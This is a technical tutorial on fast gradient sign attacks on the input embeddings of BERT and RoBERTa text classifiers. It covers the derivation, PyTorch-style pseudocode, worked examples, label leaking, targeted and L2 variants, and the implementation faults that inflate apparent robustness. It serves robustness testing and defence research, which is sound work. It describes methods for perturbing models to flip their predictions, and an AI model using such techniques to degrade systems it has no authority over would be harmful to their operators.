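# Fast Gradient Sign Attacks on the Input Embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa Text Classifiers

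## What is being attacked, and where the method came from

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds small changes to a neural network's input that make its output worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for image classifiers, where a small change makes pixels slightly lighter or darker. BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, two networks often trained to classify text, first turn text into a long list of numbers called input embeddings. FGSM can change these numbers by small amounts, just as it changes pixel values.

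An FGSM attack on a BERT or RoBERTa classifier moves each number in the input embeddings by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the model's error. If this small change flips the prediction from "negative review" to "positive review", the classifier's decision was fragile at that input. It is harder to tell whether this fragility has much to do with text that a person could type, and that uncertainty applies to every result the method produces.

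### One review on its way through BERT

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the network in *BERT* in two stages. They first trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia to guess hidden words and to judge whether one passage followed another. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on labelled examples of a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The figures below are for BERT-base, the smaller of their two models, which has 110 million parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

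Suppose someone has fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews, and the review to classify is "The film was dull." A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 (30,522 by default, according to *BERT*, in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library). It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces, so "Jacksonville" becomes "jack", "##son" and "##ville", where the hash marks show that a piece continues a word. The review becomes five tokens, one for each of its four words and one for the full stop. The tokenizer then adds a special classification token at the front and a separator token at the end, making seven.

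Each token has an ID number that picks out one row of a table. The row is a vector of 768 numbers called the token embedding. For an input of seven tokens, the attack changes 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers.

The model adds two more vectors of the same length to each token embedding. The position embedding encodes the token's place in the sequence. Without it, the layers above would receive the same set of vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The segment embedding marks whether the token belongs to the first or second passage, which BERT needs for tasks on pairs of texts. When the input is a single review, every token is marked as part of the first passage.

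Devlin and colleagues describe the input as the sum of these three vectors. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, two further operations follow the sum. One is dropout, which sets a random tenth of the values to zero during training and does nothing at test time. The other, which comes first, is layer normalisation, a technique that Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016). It takes the 768 numbers x₁, x₂, … at one position, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the model learned in training. Put together from the steps in *iRNN* (2021), a paper on running recurrent networks in integer arithmetic, the formula is:

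yᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

When an attack perturbs a token's vector before the normalisation, subtracting the mean removes any amount added equally to all 768 coordinates, so a useful perturbation has to raise some coordinates relative to others. Because the normalisation also divides by σ, the same perturbation has more effect on a token whose summed vector has a small spread.

The normalised vectors then pass through the encoder, a stack of twelve layers. In each layer a mechanism called self-attention mixes information between positions, and a small network then transforms each position separately. After twelve rounds of this, the vector at the classification token depends on every token in the review. A final layer turns that one vector into a score for each class. (In the library's code one more small layer stands in between.)

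The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. If the scores are 2 for negative and −1 for positive, the negative class gets a probability of about 0.95. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. This review is negative, so the loss is about 0.05. An attack that changed the scores to −0.5 for negative and 0.5 for positive would lower the negative class's probability to 0.27, raise the loss to 1.31, and change the prediction to positive.

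### What RoBERTa does differently

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) replicated BERT in *RoBERTa* and concluded that it was undertrained. They kept BERT's encoder architecture, trained longer on about ten times as much text, and dropped the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. RoBERTa's input layer differs from BERT's in ways that can invalidate a test if the tester handles them the same way.

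RoBERTa's tokenizer builds its vocabulary from bytes, so it can encode any string without needing an "unknown" token. Its vocabulary is larger than BERT's, with 50,265 entries according to Hugging Face's *RoBERTa* documentation, and the larger embedding table adds about 15 million parameters to the base model. A token can include the space before a word, so "Hello" is token 31414 at the start of a text but token 20920 after a space, and each has its own embedding.

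BERT's position numbers also start at 0, while RoBERTa's start at 2, because RoBERTa's code begins one above the number of the padding token (the filler that brings short texts up to a common length), which is 1. If someone writes the input layer by hand and numbers RoBERTa's positions from 0, every token gets the wrong position vector, and the robustness results don't describe the model as it was trained.

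RoBERTa's segment vectors do not distinguish one passage from another. The tokenizer gives every token a segment ID of 0, so Hugging Face's model code adds the same segment vector to each token.

### Gradients, white-box access and the size of a step

The gradient of the loss with respect to the token embeddings is a list of 5,376 values, one for each number in the embedded review. Each value is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Raising a number increases the loss if its gradient value is positive and decreases it if the value is negative. The larger the value in either direction, the more sensitive the loss is to that number. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the model. During training, the optimiser uses the gradient with respect to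 the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. In the attack, the tester leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

BERT sums the token, position and segment embeddings before applying layer normalisation. A shift in the token embedding shifts the sum by the same amount, and the gradient is the same for both. The tester can therefore add the perturbation to either the token embedding or the sum, as long as this happens before layer normalisation.

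Backpropagation requires the model's weights. A tester who has them and can compute gradients through the model has white-box access, as anyone who downloads BERT and fine-tunes it does. A customer who sends text to a company's classifier and gets back only a label lacks this access, so they cannot run the attack on that classifier directly.

"Small" also needs a definition, and the choice of definition determines the form of the attack. Let δ be the perturbation, the vector that the tester adds to the token embeddings. Its L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, and its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, changing each of the review's 5,376 numbers by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.73. The limit on the perturbation's size is ε (epsilon),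 so a statement like "the model fails at ε = 0.1" is meaningful only if its author names the norm.

### Why the best step is a sign

Let e be the token embeddings of one input, J(e) the loss for its correct label, and g the gradient of J at e. For a small perturbation δ, a first-order expansion treats the loss as a flat slope:

J(e + δ) ≈ J(e) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no coordinate of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. Under that limit the coordinates do not compete with one another, since moving one uses up none of the allowance of the next, and each term can be maximised alone. The largest value that gᵢδᵢ can take is ε|gᵢ|, and δᵢ reaches it by going the full distance ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign. So the best perturbation is:

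δ = ε · sign(g)

This method is FGSM, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The size of an entry affects how much the attacker gains from changing the corresponding input coordinate, but not how far the attacker moves that coordinate.

An L2 limit restricts the perturbation's total length, so changing one coordinate more leaves less room to change the others. The best perturbation therefore makes larger changes to the more sensitive coordinates. It is a step of length ε along the gradient g, δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's length. Many papers call this the fast gradient method (FGM), though some use that name for the sign version.

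For a gradient of (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the expansion gives a predicted rise of 0.042. The third coordinate moves as far as the first but contributes one fifteenth as much to the rise. The sign step gives the largest predicted rise inside the L∞ box, but a step of the same Euclidean length, about 0.173, along the gradient would give a predicted rise of 0.055.

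FGSM treats the loss as linear near the input. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact for logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed rising curve, because the change that moves the sum furthest in the wrong direction also increases the loss the most. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on images altered by FGSM. BERT is much less linear, so the sign step is the best step only for an approximation of its loss.

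### The linear argument and the image results

By 2014, researchers knew that image classifiers could fail on inputs almost identical to ones they got right. Finding such inputs took a slow optimisation for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these failures happen because deep networks behave too linearly, whereas a common guess had been that the networks were too nonlinear or had overfitted their training data.

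Their argument starts from a model that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, where the weights have an average absolute size of m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, while the L∞ norm of the input change stays at ε regardless of n. So in high dimensions, many negligible input changes can add up to a large change in the output.

With illustrative values of ε = 0.01 and m = 0.04, the attack can change the sum by about 0.3 through a single 768-number embedding, and by about 2.2 through all 5,376 numbers of the seven-token review. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.04, random signs over those 5,376 numbers would typically change the sum by about 0.03, roughly one-seventieth of the change from the chosen signs. On this account, the damage comes from the direction of the change, so a model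 can withstand random noise but fail badly under an attack of equal size.

The paper hypothesized that the linear explanation for weighted sums also applies to deep networks. It argued that designers build modern networks to behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train, and that an attack derived from linearity worked and needed little compute. Later evidence counts against linearity as a full explanation, but the formula for the attack does not depend on that explanation.

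The attack worked on images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of ε = 0.25 made a maxout network (a design of that period) misclassify 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A similar network misclassified under 1% of the unaltered digits. A simple one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%. In the one example given for GoogLeNet, a larger network, the predicted class of a photograph changed at ε = 0.007, which is about one step in an 8-bit image file.

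These figures do not help in choosing ε for BERT. Pixels have a fixed range and a natural threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ limit by noting that a digital image discards differences below its precision, so a sensible classifier should ignore them too. That justification does not apply to token embeddings, which have no fixed range and are not rounded off by a sensor. For them, the L∞ limit is a mathematical convenience.

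### From pixels to words

Changing a pixel from 0.500 to 0.507 produces another valid pixel, but a token can't be changed by a small amount. Its ID is only a label, and neighbouring IDs don't indicate similar tokens; the IDs of RoBERTa's two tokens for "Hello" are more than ten thousand apart. To avoid implying an order, tokens are usually fed to a network as one-hot vectors. Each vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. An attacker can't make small changes to this vector and still have a valid token, because lowering the 1 to 0.99 and putting 0.01 somewhere else gives a vector that doesn't represent any token.

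Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, got around this by perturbing the word embeddings. Embeddings are vectors of real numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them and a small step is well defined. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one vector and took a step of length ε along the gradient, with a single L2 limit for the whole text. BERT did not yet exist, and their classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words one after another. They also normalised the embeddings, because a model trained against steps of fixed size could otherwise make those steps insignificant by learning very large embeddings.

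The attack on BERT and RoBERTa combines the sign step from the 2014 image work with the idea of perturbing embeddings, which comes from Miyato and colleagues. They used the L2 gradient step instead of the sign step.

Miyato and colleagues, who introduced this perturbation for text, acknowledged in their introduction that a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and that a real adversary, who can only submit text, presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. They therefore proposed their method as a regulariser, meant to make a classifier's behaviour smoother during training so that it does better on ordinary text, rather than as a defence against attackers. Anyone who uses the same perturbation to test robustness has to deal with their objection.

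### What a tester does, in order

1. Take a fine-tuned classifier with its weights and a set of labelled test texts. Switch dropout off, and record the model's accuracy on the unaltered texts.
2. Tokenise one text with the model's own tokenizer and look up the token embeddings.
3. Run the model on those embeddings and compute the cross-entropy loss for the correct label. Hugging Face's library accepts embeddings directly in place of token numbers, for BERT and RoBERTa alike.
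4. Backpropagate from the loss to the token embeddings, leaving the weights unchanged. Each position gets its own gradient, so a word that occurs twice in a review can move in two different directions.
5. Take the sign of every entry, multiply by ε, and add the result to the token embeddings.
6. Run the model again on the perturbed embeddings, with the same position and segment vectors as before, and see whether the predicted class has changed.
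7. Repeat over the whole test set and for a range of ε. The share of texts that the model still classifies correctly at a given ε is its accuracy under attack. For a single text, the smallest ε that changes the prediction is the flip threshold.
8. To learn whether the attack corresponds to any actual text, replace each perturbed vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding lies closest, and run the model on the words that come out.

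## Computing the perturbation step by step

An attack on one text takes two forward passes through the model, with one backward pass in between. The pseudocode below follows PyTorch, the framework that runs Hugging Face's versions of BERT and RoBERTa:

```
model.eval()                          # dropout off
E = embedding_table[token_ids]        # one row per position
E = separate copy of E, with gradient tracking on

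scores = model(inputs_embeds=E, attention_mask=mask)
loss   = cross_entropy(scores, label), summed over the batch
g      = gradient of loss with respect to E

g      = g * allowed                  # 0 at padding and special tokens
delta  = eps * sign(g)

new_scores = model(inputs_embeds=E + delta, attention_mask=mask)
flipped    = top class of new_scores != top class of scores
```

Dropout must be off so that both passes go through the same network. With dropout on, each pass zeroes a different random set of values, so the tester would compute the gradient on one network and try the perturbation on another. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem with *FreeLB*, a method for training BERT and RoBERTa on perturbed embeddings, because RoBERTa's fine-tuning uses dropout. They kept dropout on but used the same random pattern for every gradient step on a given batch.

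The model receives a separate copy of the embeddings through the `inputs_embeds` argument, so each position has its own vector to perturb and the embedding table stays unchanged.

### A worked example

To keep the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, this example uses embeddings of three numbers each and replaces the encoder with a weighted sum. The text has two tokens with embeddings (0.05, −0.02, 0.03) and (−0.04, 0.06, 0.01), and the classifier's weights for them are (4, −2, 3) and (−1, 5, 2). The first token contributes 0.33 and the second 0.36, so the score s is 0.69. The classifier predicts a positive review when s is positive, and here it gives that label a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) ≈ 0.67. The true label is positive, so the loss is −ln p ≈ 0.41.

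For this loss, the derivative with respect to the score is p − 1 = −0.33. Multiplying it by each weight gives the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Here is the sign step for ε = 0.05:

| Token and coordinate | Embedding | Weight | Loss gradient | Step | Perturbed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, 1 | 0.05 | 4 | −1.34 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| First token, 2 | −0.02 | −2 | 0.67 | +0.05 | 0.03 |
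| First token, 3 | 0.03 | 3 | −1.00 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Second token, 1 | −0.04 | −1 | 0.33 | +0.05 | 0.01 |
| Second token, 2 | 0.06 | 5 | −1.67 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Second token, 3 | 0.01 | 2 | −0.67 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The perturbed values give a score of −0.16 and a probability of 0.46, so the prediction changes to negative. Each coordinate moves opposite to the sign of its weight, so the score falls by ε times 17, the sum of the absolute weights. At ε = 0.02 the score falls to 0.35 and the prediction stays positive, with a probability of 0.59. The score reaches zero at the flip threshold, ε = 0.69 / 17 = 0.041.

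Random signs are much less likely than the attack to change the prediction. Only two of the 64 possible patterns of plus and minus 0.05 over six coordinates change it. One is the attack's pattern, and the other differs from it only at the coordinate with weight −1.

The first-order estimate is that the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.69 at ε = 0.05. The actual loss is 0.78, because the loss curves upward as the score falls. In BERT, the score is also nonlinear in the embeddings, so a tester can't calculate the ε that flips the label with a single division and has to try a range of values.

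### Where the perturbation goes

Zhu and colleagues perturb the token embeddings and leave the position and segment vectors unchanged. Perturbing the sum of the three vectors instead would give the same scores, but perturbed token embeddings can be compared with the rows of the embedding table, which the tester must do to turn them back into words.

The library also supports perturbing the word embeddings alone. In *polish-reranker-roberta-v3 / modeling_roberta.py*, an adapted copy of the library's RoBERTa code, `inputs_embeds` replaces the table lookup, and the model then adds the segment and position vectors. If a tester passes in the sum of all three, the model adds the segment and position vectors a second time.

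Hugging Face's models can also return the hidden states of every layer, beginning with the output of the whole embedding block. An attack can perturb this output, but layer normalisation has already changed the scale of its values, so the same ε gives a perturbation of a different relative size than it would before normalisation.

The attack should never perturb padding tokens, but it can either perturb the classification and separator tokens or hold them fixed. Holding them fixed makes more sense when the question is about text, because nobody typing a review can alter them, and because the classifier takes its answer from the classification token's position, so a perturbation there affects the output unusually directly. Perturbing them makes more sense when measuring the model's sensitivity to its input layer as a whole. In the seven-token review, holding both fixed reduces the attack from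 5,376 coordinates to 3,840. Flip thresholds from the two versions aren't comparable, so testers should state which one they ran.

The library's masks are easy to mix up. According to Hugging Face's RoBERTa documentation, the tokenizer's special-tokens mask has 1 for a special token and 0 for an ordinary one, while the attention mask has 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. If a tester multiplies the gradient by the special-tokens mask without inverting it, the attack changes only the special tokens, which should stay unchanged.

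### Which label to use

The loss in the pseudocode can use either the correct label or the model's own prediction. Both give the same perturbation when the model classifies the text correctly. When the model misclassifies the text, a step to increase the loss on the correct label makes the error worse, while a step to increase the loss on the predicted label pushes the model away from its mistake and may fix it. The simplest policy is to attack only the texts that the model classifies correctly, where the two labels are the same, and count the others as errors at every ε.

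Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found a case where an FGSM attack using the correct label raised a model's accuracy. They trained an image classifier, Inception v3, on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM-perturbed photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and then tested it with FGSM. Its accuracy was 76.6% on ordinary photographs and 88.7% on photographs perturbed at ε = 8 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255).

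They called the effect label leaking. FGSM makes a simple, predictable change that depends on the correct label, so a model trained on such changes can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. By their definition, a label has leaked when the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the correct label but misclassifies one made without it. When they trained and tested with a one-step method that never used the correct label, accuracy fell from 77.3% on ordinary photographs to 73.4% at ε = 8, as expected from an attack.

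Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined an adversarially trained handwritten-digit classifier from the 2014 FGSM paper. It leaked at most 79 labels on 10,000 test images, too few to be noticeable among the errors the attack caused. They advised testers to use the predicted label instead of the correct one.

Using the predicted label to compute the perturbation solves only part of the problem. It prevents the attack from correcting the model's existing mistakes, since those corrections can raise accuracy under attack above ordinary accuracy. But on texts the model already classifies correctly, the perturbation is the same as it would be using the true label, so a model that has learned to recognise it will still look robust.

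*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) raises a further doubt because label leaking appeared in its experiments even when the attack used no true labels. The paper attributes the effect to training on one-step examples itself. It compared gradients to see how training had changed the loss surface and found that their correlation became slightly negative over a range of small ε, where a step in the direction that should raise the loss lowered it.

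The two explanations differ, but both concern models trained on one-step perturbations. The tester can use the correct label when attacking a BERT classifier with ordinary fine-tuning. If the classifier was trained on sign steps, the tester needs to run a multi-step attack as well as change the label.

### Pushing towards a chosen class

FGSM as described so far is untargeted: it raises the loss for the correct class and accepts whichever wrong class comes out on top. A targeted attack picks a wrong class and lowers the loss for that class:

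δ = −ε · sign(g_target)

Here g_target is the gradient of the loss computed as if the chosen class were correct. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are identical. Raising the probability of "positive" lowers the probability of "negative", so the two gradients point in opposite directions, and the minus sign in the targeted step reverses g_target.

The targeted and untargeted steps can differ when there are three or more classes, as in deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The untargeted gradient combines the directions towards the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities, so the most likely wrong class tends to have the most influence. Kurakin and colleagues tried targeting either the least likely class or a random class.

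The evidence conflicts on which of these attacks is strongest. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018), untargeted FGSM did more damage to an ordinarily trained network than the least-likely or random-class versions did. In Kurakin and colleagues' figures for Inception v3, the least-likely step was stronger than FGSM. The ordinarily trained model had 27% to 31% accuracy under the least-likely step and 37% to 41% under FGSM, for ε between 2 and 16. Those numbers come from separate training runs, so the comparison is rough. With only three classes, a tester doesn't have to choose, because trying one step towards each wrong class takes two backward passes. Counting a flip if either step succeeds makes a stronger attack than plain FGSM, so the results should be reported under a different name.

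Miyato and colleagues computed perturbations without labels so that they could train on unlabelled text. They looked for the small change to the embeddings that most alters the model's whole set of class probabilities, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At the unperturbed input, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction for the step. They therefore added a small random vector first, computed the gradient there, and took a step of length ε along it from the original embeddings.

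### Sign step or L2 step

In the worked example, the sign step at ε = 0.05 has a Euclidean length of 0.05 × √6, or about 0.122. An L2 gradient step of the same length lowers the score to −0.25, compared with −0.16 for the sign step. The L2 step lowers the score further only because it exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.05, moving the coordinate with weight 5 by 0.080 and the one with weight −1 by only 0.016.

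The two steps differ more when the gradient is spread less evenly. Here the sign step achieves 90% of the fall that the L2 step does. If the entries of a long gradient followed a normal distribution, it would achieve about 80% of the L2 step's predicted effect. The gap grows when a few words matter much more than the rest. If the gradient at "dull" were ten times as long as at each of the other six tokens in the review, an L2 step would put 94% of its squared length on "dull", while the sign step would move all seven tokens by the same distance.

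The L2 step is a more natural choice than the sign step for finding the words on which a prediction depends. The advantage of the sign step is that no coordinate moves by more than ε, however long the text is. Its total Euclidean length grows with the number of tokens, whereas a fixed L2 limit applies to the whole text, so it leaves less for each token in a longer one.

With an L2 step, the tester has to set the gradient to zero at the excluded positions before dividing it by its L2 norm. Masking afterwards removes part of the step and makes it shorter than ε.

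### What "FGM" means

Papers on text use the name "FGM" for different attacks. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), which compares attacks on sentiment classifiers, calls the sign step FGM and the version that uses the gradient itself FGVM. Both attacks run for five iterations, so the paper's "FGM" results are not one-step results. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) uses FGM for the L2 gradient step and contrasts it with FGSM.

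| Perturbation | What ε sets | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| ε · sign(g) | Largest coordinate | FGSM; "FGM" in Xu and colleagues |
| ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | Euclidean length | "FGM" in Sajad U P; "fast grad. L2" in Kurakin and colleagues |
| ε · g / ‖g‖∞ | Largest coordinate | "Fast grad. L∞" in Kurakin and colleagues |
| ε · g | A multiple of the gradient, so the length varies | "FGVM" in Xu and colleagues |
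| −ε · sign(g_target) | Largest coordinate | "Step l.l." (least likely class) and "step rnd." (random class) in Kurakin and colleagues |

Confusing these steps can reverse a result. If "FGM" means the sign step, a single step with ε = 0.05 flips the prediction in the worked example. If it means the L2 gradient step, the score falls only to 0.31 and the prediction doesn't change. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry also fails to flip the prediction, leaving the score at 0.10, even though the coordinate with the largest gradient moves by exactly 0.05.

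The differences are much larger at the size of a real model. Sajad U P trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on emails of up to 256 tokens with ε = 0.01. Each token's embedding has 768 coordinates, so a full-length email has 196,608. An L2 step of length 0.01 moves a typical coordinate by about 0.00002. Using the same ε in code for the sign step would move each coordinate by 0.01 and make the whole perturbation more than 400 times as long.

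The length of the unnormalised step, ε · g, depends on the classifier's confidence, because the loss gradient of a two-class model contains the probability of the wrong class as a factor. If the scores are equally sensitive to both inputs, a text classified with 99.9% confidence gets a step one fiftieth as long as a text classified with 95% confidence. Confident predictions then look robust partly because the attack barely moves the inputs. Dividing the gradient by its length removes this factor, and so does taking its sign.

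Each reported result should include the formula for the perturbation, the norm, the number of steps and the positions that could be perturbed, so that readers can tell which attack was used, whatever it is called.

### Faults that don't stop the program

The mistakes below all produce plausible numbers, and several make a model look more robust than it is. A tester can catch many of them by setting ε to zero, running the model through `inputs_embeds`, and comparing the scores with those from an ordinary run on the token IDs. The scores should match up to rounding. If they don't, dropout may still be on, or the tester may have added the position vectors twice. If dropout is on, two identical runs will also produce different scores.

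**Perturbing the embedding table.** Some code adds the perturbation to the model's shared embedding table instead of perturbing the embedding at each position separately. Every occurrence of a word then moves in the same direction. Suppose "film" occurs twice, and the loss gradient for one coordinate of its embedding is 3 at the first occurrence and −1 at the second. The table's gradient for that coordinate is their sum, 2, so the coordinate increases by ε at both positions, and the change at the second position lowers the loss. The predicted increase in loss from this coordinate is 2ε, compared with 4ε if the two positions were perturbed separately.

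In a batch, the embedding table's gradient also sums gradients from different reviews, so one review's result depends on which others share its batch. Comparing each text's result when run alone with its result in a batch reveals this error. If the code also fails to restore the table afterwards, the model's accuracy on unaltered text drops after the first attack.

An L2 step should divide each text's gradient by that gradient's own length. If the code instead computes one length for a batch of 32 texts, the whole batch shares a single perturbation of length ε. Each text would get a step of only about 0.18ε if the gradients were equally long, but in practice the texts the model is least certain about get most of the perturbation. This error makes the model seem more robust as the batch size increases. Printing the length of each text's perturbation will reveal it, since every length should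 equal ε.

The opposite error is to normalise each token separately. Each of the seven tokens in the short review then gets a step of length ε, which makes the whole perturbation √7 (about 2.6) times too long. Miyato et al. and Zhu et al. both measure the length over the whole sequence. The sign step avoids both errors because dividing a gradient by any positive number leaves its signs unchanged.

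With a correct attention mask, padding can't affect the classification token, so the gradient for the padding embeddings is zero and a sign step doesn't change them. If the tester forgets to pass the mask, the model treats padding as part of the text. In a seven-token review padded to 128 tokens, the attack can then change 98,304 coordinates instead of 5,376. The review's flip threshold will also vary with the amount of padding, which should have no effect. Multiplying by `allowed` stops the attack from changing the padding, but the tester still has to supply the attention mask because even unperturbed padding can alter the scores without it.

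Small gradients can easily round to zero in half precision, which many people use to save memory by storing each number in 16 bits. The smallest positive number in the common float16 format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything less than half of that rounds to zero. Suppose that changing one coordinate alters the gap between the two scores at a rate of 0.005, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.0001, and the code averages the loss over 32 texts. The gradient for that coordinate is then about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which float16 stores as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't move that coordinate at any ε.

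Gradient underflow mainly weakens attacks on confident predictions, which can make the model look robust. Counting the zeros in sign(g) at the allowed positions reveals the problem, because there should be almost none. The safest remedy is to compute everything in 32-bit precision. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass also works if nothing overflows, because the constant doesn't change the signs.

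The bfloat16 format, another 16-bit option, can represent much smaller numbers but keeps fewer digits. Near 0.05, its values are about 0.00024 apart, so adding 0.0001 to an embedding value of 0.05 may leave it unchanged. A tester can detect this by subtracting the original embeddings from the perturbed ones and checking that the difference is still ε.

Miyato and colleagues write their perturbation with a minus sign because they take the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class, which the attack has to lower. The pseudocode above uses a plus sign because it takes the gradient of the loss, which the attack has to raise. Mixing the two conventions produces a perturbation that makes the correct class more likely. Kurakin and colleagues note that if the attack works, accuracy on adversarial inputs should never exceed accuracy on clean ones. When adversarial accuracy is higher, the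 cause is either an error like this one or label leaking.

When RoBERTa receives token IDs, Hugging Face's code skips the padding and numbers the real tokens' positions from 2. When RoBERTa receives embeddings directly, the code has no way to identify padding, so it numbers every position in order from 2. With padding on the right, the real tokens get the same numbers either way because they come first. With four padding tokens on the left, the first real token gets position 6 instead of 2, and every later token is also off by four.

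Forum user wangkuiyi described a similar fault in the text-generation model GPT-2 in *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*. The model continued a sentence about a cute dog with a remark about a puppy. When four correctly masked padding tokens were added to the left of the sentence, it produced a string of "hello"s instead. The reply on the forum was that each word's position number had to stay the same regardless of padding. The fault is harder to notice in a classifier because only a score changes.

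For RoBERTa, the comparison at ε = 0 reveals the problem because only the run on token IDs has the right positions. For BERT, the comparison may not reveal it because BERT's code counts padding in both runs, so the tester has to compare a padded text with the same text unpadded.

The easiest fix is to pad on the right, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* already recommends for BERT. A tester who needs left padding can pass the position numbers explicitly, but the library's general description of that argument gives a range starting at 0, which is wrong for RoBERTa's real tokens.

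## Choosing the size of the perturbation

Published values of ε for perturbing text embeddings range from 0.001 to 5.0. They use different norms, limit the perturbation of anything from one coordinate to a whole batch of texts, and apply to embeddings of different sizes. A tester who copies ε from a paper may therefore run an attack hundreds of times weaker or stronger than the original. To choose ε, the tester has to convert the published values into comparable units and then compare them with the embeddings of the model under test.

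### Converting between norms

BERT-base and RoBERTa-base embeddings have 768 coordinates per token. A sign step moves each coordinate by ε, so its L2 length is ε√768, or about 27.7ε, for one token and ε√(768n) for n tokens. An L2 step of length ε over n tokens produces a root-mean-square change of ε/√(768n) per coordinate. For a text of 128 tokens, √(768n) is about 313.5.

| Step | Typical change in one coordinate | Length at one token | Length over 128 tokens |
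|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, ε = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.31 |
| Sign, ε = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Sign, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 31 |
| L2, ε = 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| L2, ε = 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.018 | 0.2 |
| L2, ε = 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.053 | 0.6 |

The one-token lengths for the L2 steps assume an even spread over the text, which a real gradient rarely gives.

A sign step of 0.01 is about sixteen times as long as an L2 step of 0.2, although its ε is twenty times smaller. The ratio of the lengths depends on the number of tokens in the text, and over 16 tokens it is only 5.5.

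### Published values

Most published values come from adversarial training, which uses perturbations to improve the model. Zhu and colleagues list the settings that worked best for FreeLB on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Their ε limits the L2 norm of the perturbation over the whole sequence. The best value was 0.01 for WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles. For the other tasks, it ranged from 0.15, for two tasks on whether one text answers or implies another, to 0.6, for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The appendix ties these settings to RoBERTa's training recipe and gives no separate set for BERT.

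Even within that list, the values are not quite comparable. For QNLI and WNLI, training ranks several candidate text pairs against each other, and one perturbation covers the embeddings of all the pairs together. Each ε is also an upper limit that the perturbation may not reach. FreeLB starts from random noise with a typical length of about 0.58ε and then takes a few gradient steps. On SST-2, it starts at about 0.35 and takes two steps of 0.1, so the perturbation reaches at most 0.55, below the limit of 0.6.

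Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base to resist attacks that change words or characters. They perturbed each text with a single gradient step of L2 norm ε = 0.2 for both models and all four datasets. The average text has 268 words in IMDB (film reviews) and 40 in AG News (news items). If each word is one token, a step of this size moves a typical embedding coordinate by 0.0004 in an average film review and by 0.0011 in an average news item.

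In *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*, Hoque, Rahman and Hossain (2025) trained BanglaBERT, MuRIL and XLM-R, three relatives of BERT and RoBERTa, to detect hate speech in Bengali YouTube comments. In every other pass through the training data, they took sign steps of 0.1 on the token embeddings and gave the ordinary and perturbed losses equal weight.

Sajad U P's phishing detector uses an L2 step of 0.01 and computes the perturbation once per batch of 32 emails during training. If the code also measures the gradient's length over the whole batch, the step for an average email is only about 0.0018.

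In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that parts of a network behave the same way for every perturbation within a small L∞ box. They used ε between 0.001 and 0.002 for BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT with 128 coordinates per token.

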